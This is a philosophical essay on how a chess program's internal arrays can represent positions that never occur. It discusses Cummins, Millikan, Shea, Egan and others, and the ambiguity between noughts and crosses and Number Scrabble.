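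So the array for Q does have a causal history that leads back to the actual game, through the current position rather than through Q. That history explains how the array could describe a way in which *this* game might continue. But composition also requires something to link the parts to rooks and squares, and something to determine what combining them in this way means. Since Q cannot do either, both must depend on how the program handles its symbols and on where those symbols came from.

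### Designation as dependence

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI, defined designation this way: a symbol designates a thing if, given the symbol, a system can affect the thing or behave in ways that depend on it. This definition fits computer memory well. The address of the array for Q designates the array because, given the address, the program can read the array, change it, or take a different branch of its code depending on the array's contents.

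The definition is harder to apply to the array itself. If Q is an event, the program has nothing to affect or depend on, so the array designates nothing. The array for the position worth 9 then designates nothing either, although the program treats the two arrays differently.

Restating the definition in terms of what could happen does not explain how the program can be wrong about a position. The program can affect whether the game reaches Q, since it can rule Q out by playing A. Its choice also seems to depend on what Q would be like, because it would have played B if Q had scored 4. But the score depends directly on the array, and on Q only if the array is right. With the faulty *en passant* routine, the program's choice depends on a position with an extra pawn. A definition by dependence alone would therefore imply that the array correctly designates that other position, when we want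 to say that it is the wrong array for the position the program is considering.

Unrealised positions matter to Newell and Simon's account because they held that symbol systems solve problems by search, generating symbol structures and modifying them until one is a solution. In chess, nearly all of these structures describe positions that never arise. Their definition of designation covers the program's own memory, which it can read and change, and can be extended to things the program interacts with through sensors or users. To cover an unrealised position, the definition must be supplemented with an account of what the symbol structure was supposed to describe.

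### Sloman on reference without direct links

Sloman (1985) argues in *What Enables a Machine to Understand?* that suitably programmed computers can manipulate symbols that they themselves understand. As part of his argument, he addresses what he calls the semantic linkage problem of how a person or machine can take one thing as referring to another. Sloman notes that the other thing may be remote, long dead or imaginary, so a direct causal connection between symbol and object cannot be necessary.

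Sloman begins with reference inside the machine, where the connection between a symbol and what it refers to is often causal. A symbol refers to a memory location if it makes the machine's activities involve that location, and an instruction denotes an action if it makes the machine perform it. Numbers have no location and do nothing, so they need a different account. Sloman suggests that a symbol refers to a number if the machine manipulates it, along with other symbols of its class, in the way characteristic of counting and adding.

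Something similar may work for chess positions. We could say that a sequence of 64 numbers refers to a position if the program uses such sequences in the way characteristic of chess, for instance by listing legal moves from them. The program uses the sequence for Q in the same way as the sequence for a position that has occurred thousands of times. If Q is an abstract arrangement, it is no harder to refer to than a large number nobody has counted to. Sloman's conditions for using a language also include composition, which means that what a complex symbol expresses should depend on its structure and its simpler parts.

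To explain how a program can refer to things outside the machine, Sloman starts from how axioms give words meaning. The axioms of Euclidean geometry partly define "line" and "point", because only some things could be related as the axioms require. Likewise, a person blind from birth can mean much the same by colour words as a sighted person, because so much of the meaning of these words comes from their connections with words such as "surface" and "stripe". In a vision program, data structures and procedures can take the place of axioms. If the program also uses them to guide its actions and predict the results, only some environments would fit them.

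In the 1943 account, feedback had to carry a signal from each goal. Here it limits what the program's symbols, taken together, could be about, and the program can then combine those symbols to describe states that send no signals. Sloman admits that these limits may allow more than one interpretation of the symbols.

Sloman compares two machines to show how indirect a machine's contact with the world can be. One has cameras, mechanical arms and a terminal. The other has only a terminal, and runs the same program without the parts that control the cameras and arms. Sloman argues that the second machine can still think about the same world, much as a blind and paralysed person who talks and listens can. What people tell it gives it an indirect causal link to that world, as fossils give palaeontologists a link to the past.

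A chess program that receives its opponent's moves from a keyboard is like the machine with only a terminal. It has never been in contact with a rook, but what people type depends on what happens on the board. Sloman thinks that some link like this is needed to refer to particular things, such as the Tower of London, and that without any link a thinker could have only general thoughts about an abstract possible world.

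This gives a plausible answer for Q. The typed moves connect the program to this game rather than to another that has reached the same arrangement. Q needs no link of its own, because the program describes it as a continuation of a game it is already linked to. If we disconnected the keyboard and the program searched from the opening position, it might still build the array for Q, but nothing would make that array about a particular game.

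Sloman points out that a program may store a symbol as a fact, use it to ask a question, or treat it as something to achieve, so the symbol's role depends on how the program uses it, not on its form. A robot could first use the description "cup on shelf" as a goal and later store it as a record of what it sees. Its cameras connect it with this particular cup and shelf, and cups it has seen on other shelves may have helped to give "on" its content. The description can therefore specify a future state without that state contributing anything to its content.

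### Standing in for what is absent

John Haugeland, and later Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio, proposed that representation proper begins where an internal state stands in for something absent. While a machine is in contact with a light, the light can guide it, and we may not need to say that anything inside the machine represents the light. When the machine loses contact, or never had any, something inside it has to guide it instead. On this view, we should expect to find representations in mechanisms directed at something that has not happened.

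"Stands in for" could just mean "represents", in which case the proposal would explain nothing. To avoid this, we might say that a state stands in for a thing if the system uses the state, at least in part, as it would use contact with the thing.

A thermostat has little that could satisfy this condition. Suppose it is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 18. A metal strip, always in contact with the air, bends as the air warms and breaks the heater's circuit at 20 degrees. The setting works more like the shape of the bowl, which determines where the marble comes to rest, than like a stand-in for the absent room at 20 degrees. A room at 20 degrees would switch the heater off, but the setting keeps it on while the room is colder, and the thermostat has no other use for the setting.

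A robot's stored goal also starts an activity that would stop once the goal was reached. But if the goal is a cup on the shelf, a robot that plans can check whether the cup would block a cupboard door, using the same calculation it would use if its camera had found the cup there. To that extent, the description of the goal stands in for the absent state.

Whether a torpedo represents the ship it is chasing depends on how it works. If it only turns towards the louder side, it stops turning when the ship goes silent, and there is no reason to say that it represents the ship. A different torpedo might record the ship's course and speed and, after losing the sound, steer for where the ship should be. The record then guides the steering, as the sound did before. If the ship keeps to its course, its past movement explains both the record and its arrival at the meeting point. If the ship turns away,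 the torpedo is steering for a meeting that will never happen, though its mechanism is the same.

The search program is the most extreme case, because it works with positions that no signal could have reported. The torpedo may pick up the ship's sound again and correct its record, but once the program has played A, no later move in the game can correct the array for Q. So if a faulty routine makes a position look worse than it is, the program avoids the position and gets no evidence that anything was wrong, whereas if the fault makes a position look better than it is, the program may head for it, and the mistake can then show up in play.

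One objection is that the proposal overemphasizes absence. Suppose a camera continuously shows the program the board. The current position is present and Q is absent, but the same routines handle both arrays, so it would be odd if only one array were a representation. A defender can reply that the array for the current position is also a representation, because the program could keep using it if someone covered the camera. This reply is reasonable, but it makes representation depend on the program's ability to do without the thing represented, rather than on that thing's absence.

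The condition for standing in can now apply to Q even if Q never occurs. If the game did reach Q, the program would store this same array as the current position, list the same legal moves and give it the same score. These are facts about how the program works now. They don't explain why the program would store this array for Q and not for some other position. That depends on what the rest of the program does with the 64 numbers.

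## How does its role in the search settle which position a data structure stands for?

The 64 numbers for Q may be wrong. To find out, we need to know both which position the program was supposed to describe at that point and which position the numbers actually describe. If the same facts settled both, the two positions could never differ, and the program could never misdescribe anything.

Human perception raises the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who mistakes a crumpled newspaper blowing down the street for a cat. The target of the person's brain state is the newspaper, but its content is a cat. Cummins thinks theories of representation have had trouble with mistakes because they don't let target and content vary independently. He therefore begins with a chess machine's mistake.

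### A false stalemate

The machine is playing White in an endgame. It stores a position as an eight-by-eight matrix. Row 1 of the matrix is the eighth rank of the board, so an entry for the black king in row 1, column 7 puts that king on g8. Cummins's story involves three positions. The third could be any stalemate, and the squares in the last row of the table are only an example.

| Position | Black king | White king | White bishop | White knight |
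|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1, the current position | g8 | g6 | f7 | e6 |
| P2, after Kh8, Kf5, Kh7 | h7 | f5 | f7 | e6 |
| P3, a stalemate | h8 | g6 | f7 | g5 |

In P1 the bishop is giving check, and Black's only legal move is Kh8. If White then moved the knight, Black would have no legal move and would not be in check, so the game would be drawn by stalemate. A routine called LOOK-AHEAD looks for something better. It tries Kf5, which frees h7 for the black king, and expects the reply Kh7. (Cummins uses an older notation, in which Kf5 is K-KB5. His figure has K-KB4, but the king can't reach f4 from g6 in one move.)

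To judge this series of moves, which Cummins calls M, LOOK-AHEAD needs the matrix for P2. Because of some fault, it builds the matrix for P3 instead. P3 is a stalemate, so the routine treats Kf5 as leading to a draw and rejects it. But the move was sound, because in P2 White still has a bishop and a knight, which are normally enough to force mate against a lone king.

In Cummins's terms, P2 is the target of the matrix and P3 is its content. The content depends on the form of the matrix, meaning which entries are in which places. The target depends on the function of building a matrix at that point in the calculation. The next steps of LOOK-AHEAD will treat whatever matrix they find there as the position after M, so the function of the matrix is to represent that position, which is P2. The error is the mismatch between target and content, and the same matrix would be correct if the game reached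 P3.

The target explains why the machine built a matrix at that moment (to work out where M leads), but not why it built this particular one. To explain that, a programmer would have to trace the calculation and find the fault, perhaps an instruction that moved the knight instead of the king.

Cummins's matrix has no entry for whose turn it is, which Shannon counted as part of a position. After M it is White's turn, and White has plenty of moves in P3, so P3 is a stalemate only if LOOK-AHEAD also treats it as Black's turn. In his next chapter, *More about Error*, Cummins calls an error *forced* if the system's scheme of representation cannot represent the target, and *unforced* if it can but the system uses the wrong representation. Putting the pieces on the wrong squares is an unforced error, since the matrix could have shown them on the right ones. A machine with only this matrix could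 not record whose turn it was, so its errors about that would be forced.

### How a variable gets its target

Cummins uses a variable named CURRENT_POSITION to illustrate how a program's design can fix a target. A variable is a labelled place in memory where a program stores a value. Whenever this program needs the current position, it looks up CURRENT_POSITION and treats whatever it finds there as the current position. If a fault puts the matrix for P3 there, the program will play as if P3 were on the board. The label has no effect, and the programmer could have used "X17". But programmers choose labels that fit the design, or as Cummins puts it, "We name variables after targets."

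He calls a mechanism with this kind of job an *intender*, without implying that it consciously intends anything. The intender for CURRENT_POSITION makes the current position the target, and the game determines which position that is.

Another variable, POSITION_AFTER_M, can have as its target a position that never occurs. Its target depends on the variable M, which holds a series of moves. When M holds B and the opponent's reply, the target is Q. During the search, the program stores one series after another in M, and the target changes each time. The current position, the moves in M and the rules of chess together determine the target, whether or not the program plays B.

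A mistake about the actual position therefore spreads to the hypothetical ones. If someone mistypes the opponent's last move, CURRENT_POSITION holds the wrong array, and the search works out what would follow from a position that is not on the board, even if the move-making routine works perfectly. If each array is supposed to represent a position that *this* game could reach, nearly all the arrays will be wrong.

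Cummins rejects defining the target as whatever the machine would have to represent to succeed, because success depends on many other things. For example, after wrongly rejecting Kf5, the machine might play another move that wins more quickly. The matrix for P3 would then have helped the machine, even though it was the wrong matrix for the position after M.

Some errors don't change the program's move. If the program made a mistake in building the array for the position worth 9 and scored it 900, it would still play A. *More about Error* separates the accuracy of a representation from its effectiveness for this kind of reason. A rough map that fits on one page of an atlas may be more useful than an accurate one that is too crowded to read.

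### Who reads the array?

So far we have assumed that the matrix LOOK-AHEAD built describes P3. Cummins holds that it does because the two share a structure. Millikan objects that shared structure is too easy to find, and we can see why by changing the rule for reading the matrix. Suppose we take the entry for h8 to be about h7 and the entry for h7 to be about h8, swap g6 with f5 and g5 with e6 in the same way, and read the other entries as before. Under this rule, the faulty matrix fits P2 exactly, and LOOK-AHEAD made no mistake.

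Nothing in the matrix itself excludes this rule, even though it separates neighbouring squares, and some rival readings keep neighbouring squares together. If we read every row from right to left, for example, the matrix for P1 describes a black king on b8, with White's king, bishop and knight on b6, c7 and d6. Every piece then has the same moves as before, in mirror image.

Millikan's own theory belongs to *teleosemantics*, a family of theories in which a representation's content depends on what it, or the mechanism that uses it, was selected or designed to do. Her book *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) distinguishes the producer of a representation from its consumer, which is whatever uses it. David Papineau illustrates the distinction in *Teleosemantics* with vervet monkeys, which run up trees when they hear one alarm call, look up when they hear another, and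 look down when they hear a third. The monkey that calls is the producer, and the monkeys that respond are the consumers. The first call is true when running up a tree would help the responding monkeys survive, which is when a leopard is nearby.

If we applied this directly to the chess program and looked only at its final response, many different arrays would mean the same thing. The array for Q leads the program to play A rather than B, but other arrays could have had the same effect, so they would all mean something like "B is bad". To tell them apart, we need a more detailed part of Millikan's theory, in which the consumer applies one rule to a whole family of representations.

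Her example is the dance honeybees use to show each other where to find nectar. If a bee turns the dance by 20 degrees, the direction it indicates turns by 20 degrees. The same rule covers every possible dance, including those no bee has performed. Chess arrays follow a similar rule. If we move a 3 from one place in the sequence to another, the array represents the bishop on a different square. The rule therefore gives content even to an array for a position that has never occurred.

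In the chess machine, the consumers are the routines that list moves and score positions. The routine for kings treats the entry for h8 as next to those for g8, g7 and h7. In the faulty matrix White attacks all three of those squares, so LOOK-AHEAD finds a stalemate. On the swapped reading, the black king would be on h7 and could move to h8. The machine's routines therefore fit the reading on which the matrix is wrong. The mirror-image reading also fits the routines, and we can exclude it only by looking at the moves that the program announces and people make on a board. Whether the whole program, including its announcements, could be about something else is a further problem.

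Millikan's "use" means proper use. A 2 in Shannon's array still stands for a knight even if a fault makes the routine for knights list the wrong squares, because the programmer wrote the routine to list a knight's moves. Natural selection or learning determines proper use in animals, and training would presumably determine it in a trained network.

The two theories differ over a common kind of fault. Suppose one routine stores the board from the eighth rank down, and another reads it from the first rank up. Each array shares the structure of its target. As Millikan reads Cummins, that is enough to make the array correct, even if the program fails when it uses the array. Millikan finds this peculiar, and a programmer looking for the fault would probably agree, since the array is useless to the routine that has to read it.

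After his *Reply to Millikan* (2000), Cummins and several co-authors criticized teleosemantics more generally in *Representation and unexploited content*. They argue that a representation can have content its system cannot yet exploit, and that teleosemantics cannot allow for this. *More about Error* gives a good historical example from Galileo, who used the areas of geometrical figures to represent distances, with time along one side and speed along another. If a body's acceleration is not constant, the figure has a curved side. Its area still represents the distance, but the standard geometry of Galileo's time had no way to compare such areas.

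A chess array can have unexploited content too. Before a programmer adds Shannon's penalty for weak pawns, no part of the program detects weak pawns, although the arrays already record where all the pawns are. This case poses little problem for Millikan's theory, because the program's routines already read each 1 as a pawn on a particular square, and the pawns' positions determine which ones are weak. The case would be a stronger objection if a new routine used some feature of the array that no earlier routine had been designed to read.

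### Content from what follows

Functional-role theories, also called conceptual-role theories, hold that the content of a representation depends on its part in the system's reasoning. They do not require shared structure or a history of selection. Wilfrid Sellars, Gilbert Harman and Ned Block are among their best-known defenders. For example, someone who believes President McKinley was assassinated, but cannot infer that he is dead, does not seem to have the concept of assassination.

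Millikan reports in *Reply to Alison Springle* that, for Sellars, concepts get their content from the "space of reasons". If that means the practice of giving and asking for reasons, a minimax program takes no part in it. But a broader theory might let any regular transition between internal states contribute to content, and it applies easily to Shannon's program. The array for Q describes a chess position because the program produces it by a step that corresponds to a legal move, and then scores it or lists further moves from it. No game has to reach Q for this to hold, so functional-role theories have less trouble with unrealised positions than causal theories do.

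They have more trouble with differences between programs. If every connection contributes to content, changing one connection changes the content of everything linked to it. Suppose one program values a bishop at 3 points and another at 3¼. Then no array in the first program would have the same content as any array in the second, even though both programs list the same moves from the same boards.

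Cummins suggests a repair that relies on the distinction between a system's fixed architecture and its beliefs and other attitudes. This distinction does not separate rules from opinions in Shannon's program, which has fixed routines for both how bishops move and what they are worth. Nothing in the code marks the first as a rule and the second as an opinion, so to exclude the value of a bishop from the content of an array, we would have to rely on our own knowledge of which is which.

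A functional-role theory must also avoid tying a data structure's content too closely to the occasion of its use. The search is useful only because the array for Q describes the same arrangement whether or not a game reaches Q. A crude version of the theory would imply that the array's content changes when a game reaches Q, because its role would change.

Cummins mainly objects that theories of this kind undermine the notion of error. In LOOK-AHEAD, the faulty matrix plays the role of the position after M. If that role fixed its content, the matrix would correctly represent P2. A functional-role theorist can reply that content depends on the role that matrices of this form normally have, and a matrix of this form normally leads the program to list moves from P3. That seems right, but the theorist then has to explain what counts as normal, which Millikan's appeal to selection and design was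 meant to do.

Some theories, including Block's, add a second factor to internal role, such as a causal or historical connection with the environment. In the chess program, the internal role of the array for Q could determine which arrangement it describes, and the program's connection with this game could determine which game might have reached that arrangement.

Cummins points out that these two factors are not the same as content and target. A person may think of water as a colourless drinkable liquid, while their surroundings make the thought about H<sub>2</sub>O. The two factors then differ, but the person has made no error.

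### Structure that the system uses

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, combines shared structure with function and puts tighter limits on both. He begins with *task functions*. Roughly, an outcome is a task function of a system if the system produces it robustly, for instance from many starting points, and something has stabilised the system's tendency to produce it. Natural selection, learning from feedback and deliberate design can all do this. Winning at chess is a task function of a program if the program beats many opponents from many positions and its programmers designed it to do so.

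Shea then defines a structural correspondence. Let *V* be a relation between items inside the system, and *H* a relation between things in the world. The two correspond if some function *f* pairs the items with the things in such a way that, for any two items,

$$V(v_i, v_j) \leftrightarrow H(f(v_i), f(v_j)).$$

Like Millikan, Shea thinks that this is much too easy to satisfy. He points out that, under some pairing, the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London correspond to the settlements, mountains and rivers of India. He therefore requires that the system's processing be systematically sensitive to *V*, and that *H* be significant for its task functions. The correspondence must also be a direct part of the explanation of how the system performs those functions. If these conditions are met, *V* holding between two items represents that *H* holds between the things paired with them.

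The vervets' calls do not meet these conditions, because the monkeys don't respond to any relation between one call and another. We could rank the three calls to match how high above the ground eagles, leopards and snakes usually are, but that correspondence would play no part in explaining what the monkeys do.

Shea's main positive example is the hippocampus, a part of the brain that rats use to find their way. It contains *place cells*, each of which fires when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for nearby places tend to activate one another when the rat is resting. Before the rat sets off, a series of cells may fire in an order that matches the route it is about to take. Shea supposes, as a simplification, that the rat runs through several such series and takes the route whose series is shortest. The rat would then be using a relation between cells to find out which places are close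 together. He adds that a new cell that had never responded to any place could come to represent one through its connections with the other cells.

The array for Q is like that new cell, because it has never occurred together with Q but is connected with other arrays. Let *V* hold between two arrays when the move-making routine turns one into the other, and let *H* hold between two positions when a legal move leads from one to the other. The program depends on *V* when it passes the score of 2 back from Q to the move that led there. The correspondence between *V* and *H* also helps to explain why the program wins games. So Shea's conditions seem to be met, and the link between the two arrays represents that the opponent's reply leads to Q.

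The program differs from the rat, though, because even the routes that the rat does not take run through places that exist, while Q never arises in the game. In Shea's explanation of how a correspondence is used, *H* holds between actual things. We might let *H* hold between arrangements, which the rules of chess relate to each other whether or not anyone plays them. Or we might appeal to past success. The same routines have built many arrays for positions that did arise, and the match on those occasions helps to explain why the programmers kept the routines. Both answers seem reasonable, but the second makes the content of the array for Q depend on positions other than Q.

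Shea also describes experiments by Quentin Huys and colleagues on how people look ahead. Participants moved between six boxes by pressing a left or right button, and each press won or lost them money. They had no map of the boxes and had to learn the connections by trying them. The researchers compared several models of the participants' choices and found good evidence that participants evaluated whole sequences of presses in advance. But they tended to stop considering a sequence if it began with a large loss. From one box, the best sequence of three presses lost 70 pence on the first press but gained 50 pence overall, and participants overlooked it.

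These people seem to have represented outcomes that they then avoided, much as the program avoids Q. Shea is cautious about the case because the experiments did not show in detail which brain states were responsible. He offers it as an account of how such representation is possible.

Shea suggests, as a rough test, that the best of several rival correspondences is usually the one whose accuracy most directly affects whether the system performs its task. The machine would tend to play worse if LOOK-AHEAD's matrices fitted the positions after M less often on the ordinary reading, and it would also play worse if they fitted those positions more often on the swapped reading, because its routines would then be working with misplaced pieces. The test concerns performance over many games, so an error that happens to do no harm, such as scoring a position worth 9 as 900, does not count against the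 ordinary reading.

### Is the content only a gloss?

Egan agrees that mappings are easy to find, but she doubts that a theory of how a system works needs a further natural relation that gives each state its content. She separates *mathematical content*, which concerns the numbers and other mathematical objects a device computes with, from *cognitive content*, which concerns the things around the device, such as edges or hands. On her view, cognitive content is a gloss that connects the mathematics with the ability we wanted to explain.

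One of her examples is Shadmehr and Wise's theory of how people reach for objects. The brain works out the location of the hand, $X_{ee}$, and the location of the object, $X_t$, and then subtracts one from the other:

$$X_{dv} = X_t - X_{ee}.$$

The result is the movement the hand still has to make, so this calculation also concerns something that has not happened. Egan points out that a sailor could use the same subtraction to plot a course to buried treasure, given the distance and bearing from the home port to both the ship and the treasure. The computation is vector subtraction in both cases, and it would still be vector subtraction in surroundings with no hands or ships.

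We can describe the search in the same way, as turning sequences of 64 numbers into other sequences, assigning a value to each, and picking a move from the values. This description would be enough to predict every move. Talk of rooks and kings would belong to the gloss, and so, apparently, would talk of error. With the faulty *en passant* routine, the program perfectly computes a function that leaves the captured pawn on the board. We call this a mistake only because the program was supposed to compute the function that fits the rules of chess.

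Shea argues that even if we could identify the causes of behaviour in purely neural terms, our understanding of why they produce that behaviour would still depend on what the neural activity is about. The same applies to the program. We can work out from the mathematics that it will play A. But to explain why such choices tend to beat opponents who know nothing of the code, we also need to know that the arrays correspond to what those opponents can do, which would be true even if nobody had described it.

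Egan could accept all of this. She starts from the fact that people succeed in seeing and reaching, and tries to explain how they do it, so she has no reason to deny that the computation suits its surroundings. She rejects the view that states have their contents essentially (a state with a different content would be a different type of state) and that one privileged natural relation determines those contents. The remaining disagreement is about whether correspondence and function alone settle what the array is about, or whether our interest in chess also helps settle it.

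The answer matters less for Q than for a robot's plan to put a cup on a shelf. A purely mathematical description of the array leaves out which game might have reached Q, but little about the arrangement itself. A similar description of the robot's plan leaves out much more, because the same coordinates could specify where to put a book.

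## Could the same program be about something else?

The mirror-image reading of Cummins's matrix was still about chess, but other rival readings are about a different subject. One pair of games that illustrates this is small enough to check by hand.

### One program, two games

In noughts and crosses, two players take turns marking the squares of a three-by-three grid, and the first to get three marks in a line wins. In Number Scrabble, they take turns choosing numbers from 1 to 9, without repeats, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. The games look different, but this magic square turns either one into the other:

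$$\begin{matrix}2 & 7 & 6\\ 9 & 5 & 1\\ 4 & 3 & 8\end{matrix}$$

Each row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other set of three different numbers from 1 to 9 does. So choosing a number in one game corresponds to marking its square in the other, and a winning set of three numbers corresponds to a line.

Suppose a program records a game in nine places in its memory, numbered 1 to 9. A place holds +1 if the program has moved there, −1 if the opponent has, and 0 if neither has. The program also stores a list of eight groups of three places, one of which is 2, 7 and 6. If all three places in a group hold +1, the program has won, and if they all hold −1, it has lost. The program never adds the place numbers together or works out which squares are in line.

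The program has moved at 5 and 8, the opponent has moved at 2 and 6, and it is the program's turn. Places 1 to 9 hold 0, −1, 0, 0, +1, −1, 0, +1, 0.

The program looks one move ahead for each side and scores a win as +1, a loss as −1 and anything else as 0. If it plays 4, the opponent could reply at 7. Places 2, 6 and 7 would then all hold −1, which is a loss, so 4 is worth −1. The opponent could win with the same reply if the program played 1, 3 or 9. If the program plays 7, the opponent has no winning reply, so 7 is worth 0 and the program plays it. Like the array for Q, the losing array never describes the actual game.

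| In the program | Noughts and crosses | Number Scrabble |
|---|---|---|
| +1 in places 5 and 8 | The program has crosses in the centre and the bottom right corner | The program holds 5 and 8 |
| −1 in places 2 and 6 | The opponent has noughts in the two top corners | The opponent holds 2 and 6 |
| Trial: +1 in place 4, −1 in place 7 | A cross in the bottom left corner, then a nought in the top middle square | The program takes 4, then the opponent takes 7 |
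| Score of −1 | The opponent has completed the top row | The opponent's 2, 7 and 6 add up to 15 |
| Choice of 7 | The program blocks the top row | The program takes the number the opponent needs |

The last two columns describe the same calculation. In both, each array comes from the same earlier array, leads to the same score and has the same effect on the choice of move. On a functional-role theory limited to the program's internal workings, the arrays must therefore have the same content in both games.

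A program that found wins by adding to 15, instead of using a stored list of groups, wouldn't have to be about numbers either, because a programmer could use the addition as a quick way to find lines on a grid. Even if we know that the program plays Number Scrabble, its workings don't settle which number each place stands for. We could read every place *n* as standing for 10 − *n*, so that place 7 stands for 3. The winning groups would be the same, because three numbers that add up to 15 still do after we subtract each from 10.

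### Chess and the Six-Day War

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave a more dramatic example in *Tom Swift and his Procedural Grandmother* (1978). One computer simulates the Six-Day War of 1967 and another simulates a game of chess, but the internal history of a machine running one program is "identical, step by step, to that of a machine running the other". Rapaport's *On the Relation of Computing to the World* (2015) quotes the passage, which develops a suggestion by Georges Rey.

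This wording allows the two programs to have different source code. One might have a variable called BISHOP where the other has one called TANK. A compiler, which translates a program into machine instructions, can discard these names, so both programs could become the same instructions.

*Granny's Campaign for Safe Science* (Dennett, 1991) describes the target of Fodor's paper as AI in general and procedural semantics in particular. Procedural semantics is roughly the view that the meaning of an expression is the procedure a computer carries out in response to it. The example is a problem for this view because the two machines carry out the same procedures, even though one is about bishops and the other is about tanks.

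Fodor only imagines his two programs, and a useful simulation of a war seems unlikely to match a chess game at every step. Rapaport gives real examples. One is a method for analysing x-ray diffraction data that also solves Sudoku puzzles, but only "with a few modifications", so it is not quite the same program. Another, which Rapaport credits to Robin Hill, is a computer version of the murder-mystery game Clue that relies on a single rule of logical inference and could therefore serve as a general theorem prover. Number Scrabble is better evidence than any of these because anyone can check that the match is exact.

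Rapaport asks whether such cases involve one algorithm or two. There is one if an algorithm has the form "do P", but there are two if it has the form "to achieve G, do P", because the goals differ. Rapaport thinks that people often understand a procedure better if they know its goal, but that they can carry it out without knowing. He once followed an assistant's instructions for filling in the cells of a spreadsheet and learned only afterwards that he had been adding two numbers. This shows that a procedure can work without its goal appearing in it, but the goal was still present in the situation, since the assistant knew what the cells were for.

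According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*, Fodor defended a theory on which thinking is computation on mental representations structured much like sentences. He therefore needed something other than the computation to give these representations their content, and looked to their causal and informational relations to things in the world rather than concluding that thoughts lack definite content.

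### Could a stone play noughts and crosses?

Some philosophers, most famously Hilary Putnam and John Searle, have made a much stronger claim, that we can interpret almost any object as running any program. If they are right, the problem with Number Scrabble is a small part of a larger one, because we would have no more reason to say that the program's memory is playing a game than to say that the desk under the computer is.

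In a simple version of the argument, the program passes through twenty memory states during a game of noughts and crosses while a stone slowly warms in the sun. We record the stone's temperature at twenty moments and pair the first temperature with the first memory state, the second with the second, and so on. Under this pairing, the stone's warming also counts as playing the game.

David Chalmers replied that a program has a counterfactual structure, which includes what it would have done given different input. If the opponent had moved at 3 instead of 6, place 3 would have held −1, place 6 would have held 0, and the search would have gone differently, but the stone would have warmed up in the same way. To run the program, an object must match every run the program could have had, and our pairing matched the stone only to the actual one. This requirement rules out the stone and most of the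 other objects that seemed to run the program under a clever enough pairing.

Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, in *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, add that nobody is free to choose an object's physical inputs and outputs at will. To say that certain voltages go in and certain others come out is to put forward a scientific hypothesis, which can be wrong. But they argue that a good deal of indeterminacy survives. Their example is an electronic gate with two inputs and one output, whose output voltage is high only when both inputs are high:

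| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| low | low | low |
| low | high | low |
| high | low | low |
| high | high | high |

If high voltage means "true" and low means "false", the gate computes AND, because the output is true only when both inputs are. If low means "true", it computes OR, because the output is low whenever at least one input is. The table covers every possible input, so no fact about what the gate *would* do favours one reading over the other. By contrast, a gate that turns high into low and low into high computes NOT under either labelling, so what it computes is determinate.

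For the same reason, Chalmers's reply fails to separate the two games. If the opponent had moved at 3, then on one reading there would have been a nought in the bottom middle square, and on the other the opponent would have held 2 and 3. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, counting every order of moves, and each has a counterpart in Number Scrabble that the program would have handled in the same way. The magic square's pairing therefore holds whatever the opponent does, unlike the stone's, which failed as soon as we changed the opponent's move.

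The gates also show that we can know which function a system computes without knowing what the system is about. The NOT gate's output might mean that a door is closed whenever a sensor shows that it is not open, or that a lamp is off whenever a switch is not on. The function stays the same if we exchange true and false, but it doesn't determine whether the gate is about a door or a lamp. Similarly, we know exactly which array the program for the two games will produce from any other, but we still have to ask whether the arrays are about squares or numbers.

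### Deep Blue and the brick wall

Deep Blue is the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In an online argument about what makes a computation about chess, one commenter asked whether Deep Blue contains chess in any sense in which a brick wall doesn't contain tennis. A tennis player can practise against a wall because it returns the ball.

Another commenter replied that someone who knew nothing about chess could learn its rules by playing against Deep Blue, whereas nobody could learn the rules of tennis by hitting a ball against a wall. The first commenter objected that the learner would already have to know that the machine plays a game, and how to take part. A learner who thought the aim was to have as many moves as possible and leave the opponent as few as possible would learn a different game. A third commenter thought the learner could still work out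 the winning condition by watching where the computer steers the pieces when it plays each side, assuming it is trying to achieve something.

Our program's moves fit noughts and crosses played to win, but they also fit a reversed game, played to lose, in which whoever completes a line loses. Even if we assume that the program is playing to win, someone who studied it could learn the rules of Number Scrabble from it as easily as those of noughts and crosses.

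A commenter then proposed that a computation is about something to the extent that the two share information. The usual measure is *mutual information*, which is how much learning the value of one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For a state of memory *M* and a state of affairs *X*, it is

$$I(M;X)=\sum_{m,x} p(m,x)\,\log_2\frac{p(m,x)}{p(m)\,p(x)}.$$

If a square is empty half the time, a memory location that always shows correctly whether it is empty shares one bit of information with the square, and an unrelated location shares none.

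The objection was that this formula applies to variables, and someone has to choose them. To treat a stone or a computer as a variable, we need a mapping that assigns values to its states, and with a suitable mapping we can get almost any answer. The proposal's defender replied that what matters is how much an observer learns from the process, given what the observer already knows. Suppose someone uses a complicated key to find chess games in the jostling of molecules. That person has to work out the games to write the key, so looking at the molecules adds nothing. The defender accepted that, on this account, whether a process carries out a computation depends on the observer.

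This is a good answer to the molecule example, for much the same reason that Chalmers's reply is a good answer to the stone example. But it doesn't distinguish between our two games. The magic square is a short, fixed key that works for every position, and it can be written without playing out a game. Replacing each grid position in the formula with its Number Scrabble counterpart changes only the names of the values of *X*, so the amount of information is the same.

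The measure also doesn't distinguish an accurate record from a systematically inverted one. A place in memory that always showed an empty square as full and a full one as empty would still share one bit with the square, although we would say it was always wrong. This gap is serious for Q, because an array that was good evidence against Q would count as being about Q just as much as one that was good evidence for it.

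### Connecting the program to a board

The information a program shares with physical objects can distinguish the two games if each game has its own object. Suppose a camera films a grid on a sheet of paper, and a mechanical pen draws the program's crosses. Place 6 now holds −1 because there is a nought in the top right corner, and when the program chooses 7, the pen draws a cross in the top middle square. No list of numbers affects the program or is affected by it. If the functional role of the array for the current position includes these connections as well as what happens in memory, that array is about the grid.

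The losing array is then also about the grid, though the position it represents never appears there. It has the same nine places, and if the opponent had drawn a nought in the top middle square, the camera would have put −1 in place 7.

Fresco and colleagues recommend looking outwards in a similar way in neuroscience. If a group of neurons could be computing either of two functions, they say, a researcher should look for further evidence, such as neighbouring structures that can use only one of the results. Saying only that the neurons compute one function or the other would still predict their behaviour, but would end the investigation too soon. They cite research on a neuron that helps locusts escape, where this further work was possible.

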